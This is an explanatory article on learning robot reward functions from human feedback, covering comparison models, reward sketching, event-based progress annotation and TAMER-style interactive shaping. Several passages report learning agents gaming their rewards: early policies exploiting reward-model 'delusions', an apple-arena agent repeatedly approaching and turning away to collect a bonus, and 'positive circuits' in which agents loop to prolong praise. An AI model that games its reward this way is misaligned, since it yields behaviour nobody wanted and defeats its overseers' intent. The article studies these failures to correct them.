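# Learning robot reward functions from limited and indirect human feedback

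## What a robot's reward function is and how human judgements reveal it

Reward learning is a way of working out, from people's judgements and behaviour, what score a robot should try to earn. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number that rates the result, and shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. A video game's own score can serve as this number, but a task such as setting a table has no built-in score. An engineer can write a scoring rule for a physical task, but this is usually laborious, and the rule often misses part of what people want. Reward learning instead collects judgements that people can give quickly, such as which of two short videos looks better, and fits a scoring rule to them.

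### Reward, policy, trajectory and return

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) describes a home robot that carries a mug of coffee to a table where a laptop sits. At each moment the robot is in some state, which includes the angles of its joints and the positions of the mug and the laptop. It takes an action, such as a small hand movement, and enters a new state. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. The record of states and actions is a trajectory, and one full attempt is an episode. A reward function gives each step a number, perhaps high while the mug keeps clear of the laptop and low while it is over the keyboard.

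The robot's aim is to collect a large total, which researchers call the return. In the standard definition, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also use, the return of a trajectory is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward of 1 that is ten seconds away counts as about 0.37. Training looks for the policy with the highest return on average, since the same policy can produce a different trajectory each time the mug slips or someone moves the laptop.

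### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

The easiest reward to write is 1 if the mug ends up at the right seat and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, and robots learn slowly from it. A robot that starts with mostly random movements may never deliver the mug, so every episode scores 0 and the scores give no reason to prefer one action over another. When it does succeed, the learning algorithm has to work out which of several hundred movements led to the success. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, trained a real robot arm on three tasks, starting from a policy that had already learned from a large set of demonstrations. With only a sparse reward, the robot did not improve at moving an object into a pot or opening a drawer. When they added a score for resembling earlier successful attempts and differing from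 failed ones, its success rate passed 80% on all three tasks.

*Support2Sim* (2026) trained a simulated arm on four placement tasks, changing only the reward between runs. With a sparse reward, the arm never learned to reach the object in any task, even though a quarter of its training episodes began with the object already in the gripper. With a dense reward, which scores every moment, it reached the object in all four tasks and lifted a banana in 119 of 128 trials, but it still didn't finish any task within three million steps. Sparse signals can sometimes work, though. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) proposes a method that optimises how closely a trajectory satisfies a formal description of the task. On a task called Unlock, this method succeeded 88% of the time, while two standard algorithms scored zero. It can be used only when someone can write the formal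 description.

A success signal contains no information about how a robot completes a task, apart from its speed. The robot receives a reward of 1 whether it carries a mug over the keyboard or around it.

So engineers write dense rewards, which means choosing many numbers. The reward in *Support2Sim* gives up to 1.2 points for approaching the object, roughly 1.8 to 3.85 for lining up the gripper, 4 to 5 for grasping, 5 to 5.9 for lifting, 6 to 7 for carrying, 7 to 8 for releasing and 10 for success, with penalties for jerky actions, disturbing other objects and dropping the object from a height. Computing such a reward also requires exact positions and angles, which a simulator supplies at every instant but a camera does not. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about dense rewards in general, and *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and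 colleagues, 2026) adds that in real scenes the relevant quantities are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable.

Some of the information a reward function needs can be recovered from images, but this takes work. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes a robot that only had to find an object and keep it in view. Computing the reward for this one task required an object detector and a segmentation model (which outlines the object's pixels) to process the wrist camera's images, plus a colour filter for cases where the detector found several candidates. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, note that the effort grows with every task that a general-purpose robot takes on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also warn that a simple reward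 function that only approximates the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

"Shaping" has two meanings in this literature. "Reward shaping" usually means adding helper terms to a reward to speed up learning, like the points for approaching and grasping above. *VE2VF* (2026), a paper on assembly-like tasks with a real robot, describes this practice as task-specific and slow to design. Helper terms can change which policy is best, though one family of them, potential shaping, provably does not. In "interactive shaping", a person trains the robot by giving it positive and negative signals while it acts.

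### A human signal as a noisy choice

Having a person score every moment of a robot's behaviour would take far too much human time, according to Christiano and colleagues, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. It is more practical to collect a modest number of judgements, fit a reward model (a learned approximation of the reward function, usually a neural network) to them, and use the model to score the rest. Fitting the model requires an assumption, called a choice model, about how a judgement relates to the reward the person has in mind.

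*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a model of human feedback that covers nearly every kind of input. The model treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely, but never certain, to choose options with higher reward. Using it requires specifying what the options were and which robot trajectory each one stands for. The mapping from options to trajectories, which the paper calls the grounding, is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, not button presses or shoves.

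| Human input | Options the person had | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | The chosen trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The one they showed |
| Push on the arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Stop button | Press it, or do nothing | Freezing on the spot, or carrying on |
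| Approval or disapproval | Approve or disapprove | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected |

Suppose the robot is swinging the mug towards the laptop and its owner presses the stop button. If the owner had done nothing, the robot would have completed its path. By pressing the button, the owner chose a trajectory in which the robot stands still holding the coffee. The robot can therefore infer that standing still probably has a higher reward than completing the path, and it can use this information on later days too.

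The formula for the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option almost every time. To learn from a choice, the robot starts with some belief about which reward functions are plausible and raises its belief in those that made the observed choice likely. Evidence of different kinds combines by multiplication, provided that each signal is independent of the others once the reward is given. The account is still in use: *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) builds on it.

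The formula describes people only roughly. Most methods treat β as one fixed level of noise, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes, but people's mistakes often have a pattern. The paper that proposed the formula notes that when nobody lists the options, as with demonstrations, the robot may assume the wrong set and draw worse conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a more basic objection. To choose exactly as the formula describes, a person would need a perfect estimate of every option's reward, which is a strange thing to assume of someone prone to error. Comparisons seem the least exposed to these problems, since both options are on the screen.

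### The Bradley-Terry model

With two options and β set to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The original version gives each item a positive strength and sets its chance of winning to its share of the combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, gives the form now common in reward learning. For trajectories A and B with returns R(A) and R(B),

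P(A chosen over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The returns here are generally undiscounted sums of reward over the clip. If A has a return of 2 and B a return of 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and dividing 7.39 by their sum gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. If the returns are 4 and 2, the chance rises to 88%, even though A's return is still twice B's, because the chance depends only on the difference between the returns. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

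Adding 100 to both returns, making them 102 and 101, leaves the gap at 1 and the chance at 73%. Comparisons therefore can't fix the zero point of a reward, however many there are. A person who prefers A to B may think both are excellent or both are bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. The zero point makes no difference when ranking trajectories of equal length, but it can matter when episodes vary in length, because a constant bonus at every step rewards the robot for prolonging the episode.

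Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward function undetermined. Returns of 4 and 2 with β at 1 predict the same answers as returns of 2 and 1 with β at 2, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful answering. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for several types of human input, this sort of ambiguity remains even with infinite data. They also explained why it is often harmless. If all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same policy, it doesn't matter which one the robot has learned.

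Fitting the model means adjusting the reward so that the model assigns high probability to the answers people gave. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, and each choice of B pushes the two returns closer together or reverses their order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the model is an approximation that does not require human values to be a single number.

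The predicted error rate falls towards zero as the gap widens, but real people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 88% above to 84% and caps predictions at 95%. Other researchers compare behaviours by regret instead of return, where regret is the amount by which a behaviour falls short of the best one available.

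### Rewards built from features

In the simplest kind of reward function, returns such as the earlier 2 and 1 are calculated from features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour that people may care about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features for a robot with a coffee cup: distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from the person, and how upright the cup is. The reward is a weighted sum, w·φ, where φ is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights, one per feature. Applying the weights to each feature's total over a trajectory gives the return.

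This example uses two of these features, with invented numbers. Trajectory A swings wide of the laptop but lifts the mug high, with totals of 3 for distance and 2 for height. Trajectory B passes closer and stays lower, with totals of 1.5 and 1. If the owner's weights are +1 for distance and −0.5 for height, A has a return of 3 − 1 = 2 and B has 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the same returns as in the last example. On another day the robot is holding the owner's favourite mug, so a fall would matter more. The weight on height drops to −2, the returns become −1 and −0.5, and the chance of choosing A falls to 38%. The features are the same on both days. Bobu and colleagues build their approach on the observation that what people want changes with the task, the person and the context, while the list of things that matter stays largely the same.

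Linear rewards also make it easy to see what the robot learns from one answer. If the owner prefers A, then 1.5 times the distance weight plus 1 times the height weight is probably positive. Jeon and colleagues describe this geometrically, with each comparison slicing the space of possible weights in two and the robot keeping one side. If answers are noisy, the other side becomes less likely but isn't ruled out. With only four weights to find, a modest number of comparisons leaves a small region. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the list of features, and no choice of weights can express a concern that isn't on it.

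A neural network doesn't need a list of features. It takes the raw state as input and has to learn both the features and their weights, usually from the same few answers. In one simulation by Bobu and colleagues, each trajectory was 21 snapshots of 97 numbers, or 2,037 numbers in all, and the simulated person cared about only four quantities. With so many inputs, a network can easily learn to reward a coincidence. If every clip that kept the mug away from the laptop also happened to pass on the left, a reward for passing on the left would fit the answers, but it could send the mug over the laptop once someone moved the laptop.

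Human feedback also leaves gaps, whether the reward is linear or a neural network. Merker and colleagues argue that people can't attend to everything at once, so their teaching covers some features well and others hardly at all. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) object that a single judgement of which trajectory is better overall can hide a conflict, for instance when one is faster and the other safer.

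### The steps of the job

To learn a reward from people, researchers choose a kind of input, gather it, fit a reward model to it and train a policy on the result. The best kind of input can change during learning. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative while the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Christiano and colleagues gathered input, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, so that people were always judging the robot's latest behaviour.

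Someone then has to check the learned reward for errors. To pick the better of two finished attempts, the reward only has to put them in the right order, as Liang and colleagues point out, but training pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. The last step is to test whether the reward can be reused, by checking that it still ranks behaviour as people would when the laptop is moved, the owner changes or the robot has a different object to carry.

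## Drawing progress curves over recorded video (reward sketching)

In reward sketching, a person moves through a recorded video of a robot and draws a curve that is high where the robot is close to its goal and low where it is far away. The curve gives a rating for every frame, so it has much more detail than a single judgement of success or failure at the end. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), as part of a system that reused hundreds of hours of robot recordings as training data for new tasks.

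The system was a response to a shortage of data. A video game can run much faster than real time, but a robot arm can't, so old recordings are valuable even if the robot was doing a different task. These recordings lack a reward for the new task, and sketching is a quick way to add one.

### From demonstration to deployment

The robot was an arm with a two-fingered gripper, working over a basket 35 centimetres square. It acted ten times a second, and an episode lasted up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds. To introduce a new task, such as stacking a green block on a red one, an operator demonstrated it several times by remote control. About 15% of the human demonstrations failed. Operators could also take over from a policy mid-attempt and then hand control back, which produced recordings of situations that needed fixing.

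Cabi and colleagues stored their data in a database they called NeverEnding Storage. It held demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies, and runs of a simple script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times. They collected more than 400 hours of video from several cameras, along with the arm's actions and sensor readings.

Annotators then sketched reward curves for a selection of the recordings. The screen shows a video frame above a blank plot. As the annotator moves the cursor along the plot, the video moves with it, and the height of the curve at each point becomes the reward for that frame, from 0 to 1. A green band at the top marks frames where the robot has achieved the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way, and a full episode has 200. The annotators sketched curves for recordings from older tasks as well as demonstrations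 of the new one, so that the reward model would also have examples of behavior irrelevant to the new task.

A neural network learned from these sketches and then scored every recording in the database for the new task. The sketches covered only 894 episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking and 585 for lifting a cloth. The dataset for the two block tasks contained about 37,900 episodes, so the sketches for each block task covered the equivalent of 2–3% of it.

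The last stage was offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from stored data without running the robot. Little of the database was relevant to any one task, so each training batch took a quarter of its data from recordings of the target task and the rest from the whole database. The researchers then ran the most promising policies on the arm and saved those attempts for more sketching.

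### Learning the order of frames instead of their height

Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better than others, but often disagreed about the overall scale. When the gripper closes on the block, one person might draw 0.4 and another 0.7. A network trained to reproduce both numbers from the same image can only predict something in between. They therefore trained the reward model on pairs of frames from the same episode, where both values come from the same curve.

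They used two penalties. In the formulas below, s is the height in the sketch and r is the reward that the model predicts. The ranking penalty applies to two frames A and B when the sketch puts A more than 0.2 above B:

L_rank = max(0, r(B) − r(A) + 0.1)

The success penalty applies to single frames, and depends on whether the sketch reaches 0.85, the line that separates success from failure:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r) if s > 0.85

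L_success = max(0, r − 0.7) if s < 0.85

The total loss is L_rank + 10 × L_success. Both terms are hinge losses, which fall linearly as the prediction improves and stay at zero once it is good enough.

Suppose the annotator drew 0.9 at frame A and 0.5 at frame B, and the model predicts 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B. The sketched gap is 0.4, so the ranking penalty applies. The model ranks the two frames in the wrong order, so the penalty is 0.60 − 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.15. Frame A is a success according to the sketch, but its prediction is 0.35 below 0.9. Frame B is a failure and its prediction is below 0.7, so it adds nothing. The total is 0.15 + 10 × 0.35 = 3.65, almost all of it because the prediction for frame A is too low for a success.

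If training raises the prediction for A to 0.92, both penalties vanish. The prediction for frame B can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.7 without a penalty for this pair. This leeway allows annotators to draw on different scales. They only have to agree on when the task counts as done. That agreement is useful because comparisons alone would not determine the reward's zero point or scale.

The Bradley-Terry penalty never quite reaches zero, so it always pushes the scores of two options further apart, whereas the ranking penalty stops at a gap of 0.1. A single 200-frame sketch also yields 19,900 pairs of frames to compare, although these provide far less information than 19,900 separate answers because neighbouring frames look so alike.

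Other researchers have also had trouble with the scale of human scores. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a later DeepMind project, used a similar sketching interface to judge people and software agents carrying out spoken-style instructions in a virtual playroom. Graded curves took raters too long to draw and were hard to keep consistent across raters and instructions, so the researchers asked instead for a small spike at the moment of success, if there was one. They also limited clips to 60 seconds when raters were judging whether an instruction had been followed, because longer clips required more concentration and a steadier hand. In these judgments of human players, about 92% of individual verdicts matched the majority. But a spike gives only a sparse reward, which progress curves were meant to improve on.

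In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people watched agents play three simple games and scored them live. They gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Live scoring is harder than sketching because people can't rewind, so scores for recorded video are probably more consistent. The result still suggests that one person's scoring scale can change over time, as well as differ from other people's.

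### What the robots learned to do

Cabi and colleagues tested the final policies on the real arm under three conditions. The normal condition used rectangular green blocks that were common in the training data and large red objects near the centre of the basket. The hard condition used more varied objects, with smaller red ones in varied places. In the unseen condition, the green objects were new to the robot. The table gives success rates in that order for the full method and for versions with some part removed.

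| How the policy was trained | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Without the random-movement recordings | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| With recordings of the target task only | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Predicting only the average return | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

Each condition was tested from only ten starting positions, so a difference of ten points can come from a single attempt. The drop in the third row is much too large to explain that way. A policy trained only on recordings of the target task almost never succeeded, even though these seem like the most relevant data. Even recordings of aimless movement helped, most of all with unfamiliar objects. The last row tests a change to the learning algorithm, which normally predicts a range of possible returns for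 each action. On the separate cloth task, the full method succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts.

The data comparisons kept the reward function fixed, so they are good evidence for scoring old recordings with a learned reward. They don't compare the ranking penalty with fitting the sketched heights directly, or compare sketching with another kind of feedback. The argument for learning from the order of the heights is based on the disagreements the researchers saw among annotators.

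Another experiment trained a policy from scratch, without the database, to insert a USB key into a computer's port using only images from wrist cameras. People first gave 100 demonstrations and sketched progress curves for them. The arm then practised while an annotator added sketches and the reward model and policy kept learning. The success rate, averaged over three runs, passed 80% within eight hours, and the annotator drew about 65 extra sketches per run. The task was narrow, and the gripper started within a few centimetres of the port.

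### Delusions and their repair

The first policies for a task often performed badly because they exploited errors in the reward model. Cabi and colleagues use the term "delusions" for these errors, in which the model gives high rewards to behaviour that nobody wants. They arise because the first sketches come from demonstrations, which include few of the odd situations that a half-trained policy gets into. The model has to extrapolate to those situations, and some of the rewards it predicts are too high.

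To fix this, someone watches the policy run, picks out episodes that show the delusion, and sketches low reward curves where the model had predicted high ones. The researchers retrain the reward model on the enlarged set, score the database again and train a new policy. They typically went through this cycle two or three times per task before the predictions were satisfactory. In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to place it on the red block, and the third succeeded. Each policy also had more recordings to learn from than the one before, so the better reward model doesn't explain all of the improvement.

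This procedure can only catch a delusion after a policy has acted on it, when a real robot could already have broken a mug. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors before the agent acted. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena, in one version without falling off the edge. They trained a network to predict the video that would follow from any sequence of actions, and hired contractors to sketch rewards over the predicted clips. After collecting 500 sketches of random behaviour, the researchers searched for sequences that the reward model scored especially high or low, and obtained 200 more sketches of those. The contractors could then see the agent reach a cliff edge in a predicted clip, and mark it as bad, before the agent acted in the arena.

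### Checking the quality of sketches

Unlike the team behind the DeepMind robot project, Rahtz and colleagues trained their reward model to reproduce the heights of the curves, so all contractors had to use the same scale. On a plot running from −10 to 10, they were to draw 0 with no apple in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, 7.5 for a closer one and 10 only when the agent was very near. The curve had to drop to −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. Contractors could go over the curve several times until it looked right.

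Sketching this precisely took about 90 seconds per 50-frame clip, according to the paper, although its total of 700 sketches in ten hours implies an average closer to 50 seconds. Those times amount to roughly 30 to 60 frames a minute, whereas Cabi and colleagues report hundreds. The strict scale may not account for the whole difference, because the clips were also often blurry, which made distances hard to judge.

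The researchers checked the sketches before relying on them. They laid many of them out in a grid and quickly scanned them for anything strange. Then they trained a small reward model on the sketches and sorted them from worst fit to best. Sketches that differ from the pattern in the others tend to end up near the top, and the worst-fitting ones usually did have serious mistakes. The researchers corrected those, retrained the model and sorted again until they found no more problems. A sketch can also fit badly because it shows something rare and important, so a person has to look at it before changing anything.

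The researchers also counted how many sketches, after rescaling to the range −1 to 1, stayed near zero throughout and how many went above 0.7 or below −0.7. These counts can reveal gaps in the data that no single sketch would show. For example, only about ten of the first 500 clips for each version of the arena showed the agent eating an apple. To include enough of such moments in training, the researchers filled 40% of each batch with frames close to an apple and 30% with frames close to a hazard.

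Even with clean sketches, the reward model was hard to evaluate. Rahtz and colleagues found that its error on held-out sketches poorly predicted how well the agent performed, partly because the sketched clips didn't match the situations the agent later reached, and partly because the agent's behaviour depended on exact reward values, which varied from sketch to sketch. The most informative check was to steer through the predicted world by hand and watch the reward change, but this was too slow for comparing many models. They chose the model's settings by running agents in the arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible for a real-world task where safety matters.

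Even so, an agent trained from the curves ate two of the three apples on average in the cliff-edge arena, while one trained from labels of "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" ate barely one. With so few examples of an apple being eaten, the labels gave the model almost nothing to learn from, whereas a curve that rises as the agent approaches an apple is informative even if the agent never reaches it. Performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches. That number may not apply to other tasks, because by then the blurry predicted video may have been limiting the agent.

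### Tasks that a curve doesn't suit

Sketching requires people to judge which of two moments is closer to the goal. Cabi and colleagues name two kinds of task where this is hard. In walking, the legs repeat the same positions, and no point in the cycle is closer to the goal than another. In tasks where speed matters, a still frame of a robot setting a mug down gently can look the same as one of it slamming the mug down. An annotator can see the difference in the video, but a reward model that receives one moment at a time may not be able to detect it.

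Tasks with several stages cause a related difficulty. In the apple arena, the curve followed the distance to the nearest apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 points for each time the predicted reward went above 0.7 and then fell below 0.1 within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had eaten an apple. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again. (Rewards that pay for progress at every step have wider problems, which come up later under policy training.)

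One curve for the whole task would avoid the need for a bonus, but both the annotator and the reward model would have to keep track of everything that has happened so far. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of progress rewards that when a robot packs several identical objects, picking up the first can look just like picking up the second. They also warn that dense human annotation is expensive and subjective, particularly for long tasks that people can complete in several valid ways.

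### Marking events instead of drawing curves

Several projects from 2026 still use progress curves but no longer ask people to set their values. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, compared ways of annotating robot video at NVIDIA, with 12 annotators and 100 recordings. For some annotations, people gave numerical progress scores. For others, they marked the end of each subtask, stretches where the robot was clumsy or lost ground, or both. Two reviewers then checked whether each annotation followed the instructions.

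| What annotators supplied | Minutes of work per minute of video | Accepted without revision |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |
| Subtask boundaries and quality marks | 1.5 | 90% |
| Quality marks only | 1.4 | 90% |
| Subtask boundaries only | 1.1 | 96% |

Numerical scoring was the slowest and least reliable method, though it isn't quite the same as drawing a freehand curve. Acceptance measures whether people followed the rules, which is easier when the rules require less. Marking subtask boundaries did best on both measures, but boundaries can't show that a robot dropped something halfway through a subtask, so Cao and colleagues chose the combination.

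A fixed set of rules turns the marks into a curve. Each subtask counts for an equal share of total progress. Within a subtask, ordinary movement raises the curve 20 times as fast as clumsy movement, and a physical failure resets that subtask to zero but keeps the credit for earlier ones. In one recording, a robot had finished six of the nine subtasks in building a model aeroplane and was inserting a screw. The curve had reached 76% when the screw slipped, and it immediately fell to 67%, the credit for six completed subtasks. It stayed there for 19 seconds while the robot fetched a drill, took it to the empty hole and put it back. After the robot picked up the screw again, the curve climbed to 78% as the screw went in.

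People still have to choose some of the numbers behind these curves. The peak of 76% came from a rule that an attempt ending in failure is credited with at most 95% of its subtask, and less if it was shorter than nine seconds. The researchers set the 95% cap and the nine-second threshold for this subtask after studying more than 20 trial runs. Retraining an existing reward model, RoboMeter, on the resulting curves improved it. On the aeroplane task, it scored a well-executed moment above a poor one from another episode in 84% of pairs, compared with 64% when it was trained on its original kind of target. The test used only 12 poor moments per task.

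*Event2Reward* (2026) stays closer to the original idea of learning from order. Annotators mark where progress stalls, where it reverses and where the robot recovers. The researchers convert these marks into comparisons between moments in the same recording, and the reward model learns numerical values from them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, also labelled the recordings, and its labels matched those of independent human annotators on the main category for about 88% of 8,146 recordings. That figure covers only recordings that the researchers kept, so agreement on the raw collection could be lower.

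Other projects simplify the judgement differently. In *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), annotators watch the whole attempt and then divide it into stretches of rising and falling progress. In *FLORA* (2026), they fill in a table with each action's start, end and a verdict on how it went. If an action is poor or fails, they must also describe what went wrong. A program then applies the verdicts to individual frames, at 30 frames per second. Neither format records how much better one moment is than another, as a sketch is meant to.

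People also score progress to compare finished policies, without a reward model. The interface in *ACAP* (2026) looks much like a sketching tool, with camera video beside a progress curve, but annotators mark milestones instead of drawing. When the task is to put four flowers in a vase, for example, each flower earns 25%. Annotators can't see which policy they are judging. The final score is the area under the curve, so a robot that reaches the same milestones sooner scores higher.

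Human scorers can disagree here as well. *RoboDojo* (2026) averages the scores of three evaluators who work independently and double-blind. *RoboChallenge* (2025) divides ten points among the stages of a task and deducts half a point each time the robot retries a stage. A robot that succeeds after many retries can therefore score lower than one that needs no retries but fails at the last step.

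## Approving and disapproving while the robot acts (interactive shaping)

In interactive shaping, a person watches the robot live and presses one button when it does well and another when it does badly. Unlike someone sketching a progress curve from a recording, they can't rewind, but they can see the behaviour change within minutes. Spoken words can carry the same signal, and so can facial expressions and brain activity, which a later section covers. Trainers don't need to know how to program or operate the robot, as long as they can judge what it is doing. Their feedback is hard to interpret because each signal arrives a moment after the behaviour that prompted it, and researchers disagree about whether people grade the action itself or the robot's improvement.

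### How TAMER learns from a button press

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which most of the later work either extends or disputes. The agent, which can be a robot or a player in a game, learns a function Ĥ(s, a). This is its prediction of the signal that the trainer would give for action a in state s. At every time step it does the following:

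1. It checks whether the trainer has sent a signal since the last step. If not, it skips to the fourth step, because silence may only mean that the trainer has looked away or stopped training.
2. It spreads the signal over the recent steps that might have prompted it.
3. It adjusts Ĥ so that the predictions for those steps fit the signal better.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted signal in its current state.

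Spreading each signal over several steps allows for the trainer's reaction time. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, a driving task, it acted about every 150 milliseconds, so several actions went by before anyone could press a key. Knox and Stone therefore assumed a probability distribution for the delay, with no chance of a response in under 0.2 seconds. Each step's weight, called its credit, is the probability that the signal was meant for that step. For Mountain Car, they treated every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely, so a 150-millisecond step that falls wholly inside that range has a credit of 0.15 / 0.4, or 0.375.

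Suppose the trainer sends a signal of +1, and it falls on three steps with credits of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The agent had predicted signals of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for them. The weighted prediction is

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25

and the error is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With a linear model, the agent changes its weights in proportion to the error, the credit and a step size that the designer chooses. If the step size is 0.2 and the three steps have no features in common, the predictions rise by 0.0375, 0.075 and 0.0375. Neighbouring moments usually do share features, so in practice one signal also changes the predictions for similar situations that the trainer never judged.

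The agent doesn't explore by taking random actions. A trainer who dislikes an action keeps disapproving until the agent predicts a lower feedback signal for that action than for another, which it then tries. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this fails when the trainer doesn't know about a better action.

### Why TAMER ignores the future

TAMER in effect sets the discount rate γ to 0, so it uses only the signal it expects for the next action. This can work even for a robot that has to plan, because trainers may take long-term effects into account. Someone who disapproves when the robot swings a mug towards a laptop, for example, is already thinking of the spill that could follow. If trainers judge actions this way, the robot can use their signals to identify the best action without adding up future signals.

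Another, more practical reason is that people praise too much. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen. On average, 69.8% of their signals were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. The researchers suggest that people may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or may have given up on negative signals because she didn't visibly react to them.

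In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) identified a problem that this surplus causes for an agent that values future reward, which they call "positive circuits". In a task that ends at a goal, reaching the goal also ends the praise, so the agent can earn more by going in circles. As an invented example, suppose a trainer gives an average of +0.2 per step while a robot wanders in a loop, and +1 for each of the five steps that lead to the goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the loop is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20 and the route to the goal only 4.9. With γ at 0.75, the loop is worth 0.8 and the route 3.1. With γ at 0, the robot compares only the immediate rewards, 0.2 and 1, and heads for the goal.

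Knox and Stone noticed that every earlier project using human signals had discounted the future unusually heavily, which nobody had pointed out before. Projects with programmed rewards rarely use a discount factor γ below 0.9, while those with human signals had used values as low as 0.7. One of them used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 0.13 times as much as an immediate one.

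Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) write in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that the trainer has to micromanage the agent. Praising a robot for reaching its destination isn't enough, because it also needs signals to learn which way to turn at each corner. Knox and Stone found that they could reduce this micromanagement by making the task continuous, so that reaching the goal no longer ended the session. Their algorithm VI-TAMER then became the first to learn successfully from human signals while taking future reward into account. But it updated its estimates for every possible state in each sweep. When they concentrated the updates on states near the agent, as a more complex task might require, the surplus of praise caused problems again, even in continuous tasks.

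### From Tetris to a physical robot

TAMER agents learned Tetris very quickly from human signals, but their peak performance was low. Nine people trained the agents, with two practice runs before the one that counted. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. One earlier learning method cleared about 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. A genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games but eventually cleared 586,103 lines a game. Most trainers had stopped giving signals by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

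The results for Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, were similar but less dramatic. Agents trained by 19 people did better than a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five episodes, and then the algorithm caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled social robot at MIT. They describe this as the first time a robot was successfully taught purely by free-form human signals. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. It chose an action based on its distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved around the room, both measured by a motion-capture system. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. A third button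 switched learning on and off, and a fourth made the robot stay still for safety.

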